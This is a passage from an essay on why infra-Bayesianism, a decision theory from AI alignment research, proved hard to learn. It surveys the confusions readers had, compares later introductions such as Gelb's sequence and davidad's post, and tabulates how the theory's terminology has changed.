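The replies to Demski describe how readers struggled to get into the theory. One had "read" four of the posts, then opened a later one hoping for a summary, but it was huge. Only after searching for lectures on inframeasure theory and finding none did this reader realise that the posts were original research and not an account of an established subject. Another, with a background in mathematics, said it was hard to judge whether the theory was worth the effort without already knowing what it was about. People asked for a list of common questions, a text consisting only of examples, a recorded talk, and a self-contained article of five to fifteen pages. A later comment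 confirms that someone got the job.

One commenter suggested offering a bounty instead, and another doubted that anyone would take on such a long project for the chance of a prize. A year later, somebody offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry was exactly what the sponsor had asked for. The sponsor paid three quarters of the money, $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a non-technical explanation, and praised it as the only introduction so far whose conceptual frame differed substantially from the original's.

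### Rewriting the introduction

Most later authors introduced the problem first and the formalism later. A distillation from May 2022 starts with a world of two bits. A Bayesian agent allows for the worlds 00, 01 and 10, but the true world is 11. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain of 10, which is false. An agent whose hypothesis specifies only that the first bit is 1 avoids this mistake. The post then explains the maximin rule and uses the Nirvana construction to solve Newcomb's problem. A-measures appear only in the comments.

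Appel came to think he could explain much of the theory better than his posts did, and started a "living textbook" that he would keep up to date. He recommended its exercises as the best introduction, because readers could use them to reinvent much of the theory. But he hadn't calibrated their difficulty, which required people to work through all of them, and few did.

A later redistillation was about 12,000 words of dense mathematics. Its author recommended a more elementary companion piece to readers who found it too technical.

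Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began to appear in 2025, has five parts. The first, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives only the motivation, using the coin sequences and Bob's bets described earlier. The second, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, teaches ordinary reinforcement learning in the notation that the later parts need, and explains policies and environments using the example of a bird choosing among three levers. Part three covers credal sets and learnability, and part four covers decision processes. Gelb introduces more general objects only in part five, where she needs them for Newcomb's problem and related problems.

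Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend Gelb's sequence over their own. They say theirs uses obsolete notation and wasn't written with teaching in mind, although it contains some results that appear nowhere else.

In July 2026, the researcher known as davidad published a short introduction to imprecise beliefs. He represents a belief as a function that assigns every probability distribution a level of inconsistency with what the agent believes. Adding the levels of two beliefs combines them. This function grades distributions, whereas a credal set only separates the allowed ones from the rest. Bayesian beliefs, credal sets and a large class of infra-Bayesian beliefs are all special cases. One reader found this more natural than credal sets or worst-case rules, and asked for toy applications.

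### Two kinds of uncertainty in one formula

The agent averages over its hypotheses using a prior, but takes the worst case within each hypothesis. The formula for V(π) combines both steps, and readers tend to remember only one of them, which causes many misunderstandings.

One reader of Demski's advertisement couldn't find an explanation in words of what an inframeasure was, and guessed that the point was "to put some bayes in your bayes", with one Bayesian model reasoning about others. Another asked whether beta distributions were infradistributions. They are, but only in the trivial sense that every ordinary distribution is one. A beta distribution gives a weight to every possible bias of a coin, so an agent can average the biases into a single chance of heads. Both readers had missed that a credal set has no such weights. A reply gave the first reader a better explanation: an infradistribution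 generalises a set of distributions, and the agent reasons about the worst case over the set.

A reader of the May 2022 distillation made the opposite mistake. The post described an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over a set E of environments. The reader asked what was in E, because an agent that considered every possible environment would "do some crazy things". The author answered that for Newcomb's problem E contains one environment for each policy Omega might predict, and that in the full theory the agent has many hypotheses, each with its own probability and its own set. The post had left out the prior, so even a careful reader could think the agent was paranoid. The meteor argument described earlier arose from the same confusion between a hypothesis that allows a disaster and the assignment of a small probability to such a hypothesis.

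That answer also introduced an error. The reader had asked whether the set contains almost all probability distributions, and the author thought it did. But a useful hypothesis has to exclude many distributions. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" rules out any distribution that gives an even bit a nonzero chance of being 1, and its guarantee depends on excluding them.

A reader of the 12,000-word text came closer. This reader was tempted to think that the agent keeps a convex set of distributions, eliminates those it sees to be impossible, and judges each action by its lowest expected value among the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong but couldn't say why. It leaves out how the agent updates the distributions that remain. In Ellsberg's urn, every distribution in the set gives "not green" a probability of at least 1/3, so the announcement eliminates none of them,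 and conditioning each separately overturns the agent's plan. The reader's version also has no prior, so evidence can favour one hypothesis over another only by refuting the other outright. The description is almost right for an agent that has a single hypothesis and chooses its whole policy in advance, though that agent doesn't need the elimination step.

### Prerequisites from several fields

The full theory uses measure theory to define a-measures, convex duality to connect the two forms of an infradistribution, and reinforcement learning to define policies and regret. Its main examples come from decision theory, and few people know all four subjects. The reader who proposed the elimination rule knew some linear algebra but got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set, and asked whether understanding the theory required learning topology and measure theory in full.

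Part of this burden arises even without sets of probabilities. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is about ordinary environments, and it already needs topology to prove that a best policy exists. Gelb shows that the set of policies is compact, meaning here that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. She also shows that expected loss varies continuously with the policy. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches its minimum, so some policy has the lowest expected loss. The proof needs these tools because the agent acts forever and may randomise. With three rounds and no randomising, there would be finitely many policies, and one could compare them all.

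The order of topics in the 2020 posts made the theory harder to learn. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy give a reason for a-measures before defining them, using a coin game much like the one at the end of the section on updating. But they give it in the same post that first mentions sets of environments, so readers learn that plain sets aren't enough before they have used one to make a decision. Diffractor and Kosoy also introduce measures with negative parts in that post, though they assure readers that these can be ignored in the final results. In the thread under Demski's advertisement, the person who explained infradistributions knew that updating each distribution separately doesn't work but had forgotten why, and Kosoy had to supply the reason, which is dynamic consistency.

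### Examples that answer the wrong question

Introductions that avoid heavy mathematics rely on a few examples, most often Newcomb's problem, and these can mislead. A reader of the May 2022 distillation asked what the theory added to evidential decision theory, which also one-boxes. The author agreed that the two theories give the same answer there and pointed to counterfactual mugging, where only the infra-Bayesian agent pays. Another reader asked why one shouldn't just combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory, and whether infra-Bayesianism had any advantages outside such puzzles. It does, because its main purpose is to give guarantees when no complete hypothesis is true, but Newcomb's problem illustrates this poorly.

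Davidad's opening example caused a longer argument. In it, a coin's chance of heads differs from 1/2 by more than 0.05, in an unknown direction. You can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has a chance of 0.45. Davidad pointed out that no probability distribution for the coin makes the die the best bet, because either heads or tails must have a chance above 1/2. Yet the die is the right choice if Omega may have rigged the coin against you.

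A reader objected that one could be certain that the coin always lands the opposite way to one's bet. Davidad replied that this belief gives a different chance of heads for each bet, so it isn't a distribution over how the coin lands. This satisfied one commenter, but others went on arguing. The reader's belief is an environment in the sense of the first section, and a Bayesian agent can hold it. Davidad's example does work, but only against an agent that assumes, as Bob did, that its choice doesn't influence the facts.

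Shortening an argument can also weaken it. The May 2022 distillation claims that an agent can't model a world that contains it, because the agent can't hold a complete model of itself. A reader pointed out that a program can print its own source code, and that a compressed description of the world could leave a gap where the description itself belongs. The agent's limited size only prevents it from having a separate description for every possible state of a larger world. The objection doesn't affect the post's other argument, that the agent has less computing power than the world requires.

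### Changing names and definitions

Introductions to infra-Bayesianism also use different terms and conventions, which readers have to translate. The 2020 introduction said later posts would cover "infra-POMDPs" (a POMDP is a Markov decision process whose states the agent can't observe directly). Gelb calls her version "supra-POMDPs". She also measures loss instead of reward, so the worst case is the highest expected loss and the maximin rule becomes a minimax rule.

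| Idea | Original sequence | Later texts |
|---|---|---|
| What a hypothesis allows under each policy | Belief function | Law, or causal law |
| Closed convex set of ordinary distributions | Crisp infradistribution | Credal set |
| Decision process with a credal set for each transition | Infra-POMDP | Supra-MDP or supra-POMDP |
| Bandit whose hypotheses are partial | Unrealizable bandit | Imprecise bandit, then robust bandit |
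| Rule of choice | Maximin utility | Minimax loss |

The central term, "infradistribution", has also changed meaning. In the original sequence it is a set of a-measures, but the May 2022 distillation uses it for any convex set of ordinary distributions. In the comments, its author said that the full theory uses measures with a total of at most 1, along with an offset. But the total can be larger. In the urn example where green pays 1/2, one minimal point puts 1/2 on red and 1 on blue, for a total of 1.5.

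Some of these changes reflect progress in the theory. Appel came to see the Nirvana construction, at first a "weird hack that happens to work", as a natural consequence of the mathematics. In the thread under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy said it wasn't clear which kind of infradistribution the theory needed. Physicalism seemed to require one kind, while her early work on learning seemed to require a much narrower one. When a reader asked for a version of the 12,000-word text in very simple words, its author hesitated because the foundations had changed so much since it was written.

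### The subject or the exposition?

Some evidence supports Shimi's view that the subject itself is hard. Demski had the background, patience and motivation, and still couldn't use the theory. The 12,000-word text was written to explain it again, but lost readers at the same places as the original.

But the central idea is much easier than the sequence made it look. People who had failed to understand it from the posts understood it from Filan's interview. Shimi showed that the finite case needs only linear algebra, and Gelb covers material up to learnability and decision processes using plain credal sets. The evidence that her order works better is thin, consisting mainly of the original authors' recommendation and a comment that called part one the best explanation the reader had seen.

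The exposition therefore seems to be why so many people never reached the main idea. Someone like Demski could reach it and still not be able to use it because the subject itself is difficult. In 2020, it was also hard to know what a beginner could skip. Kosoy and Appel expected the update rule to be central, and only later work on bandits showed how much one can prove about learning without it.

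### What the simpler introductions leave out

Readers who stop after part four of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* will not have learned about offsets. For most purposes this does little harm, since the regret bounds for robust bandits need only credal sets. But it matters to readers who want to build an agent that reconsiders its plans along the way, because they would naturally condition each distribution separately and run into the reversal in Ellsberg's urn.

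The May 2022 distillation leaves out the prior, which is a more serious omission. Without the prior, the theory looks like plain maximin over one enormous set, and the usual complaints about paranoia would be justified. One sentence about weighted hypotheses would have prevented much of the confusion in the comments.

Davidad's introduction leaves out the most, because it covers beliefs but not policies or learning. It relates infra-Bayesianism to similar theories, but doesn't explain that Kosoy and Appel chose to use the worst case in order to guarantee a level of reward. His way of updating adds the inconsistency of each distribution with the new observation. It ignores what the agent would have won if it had observed something else, so it can't preserve both of Ellsberg's preferences.
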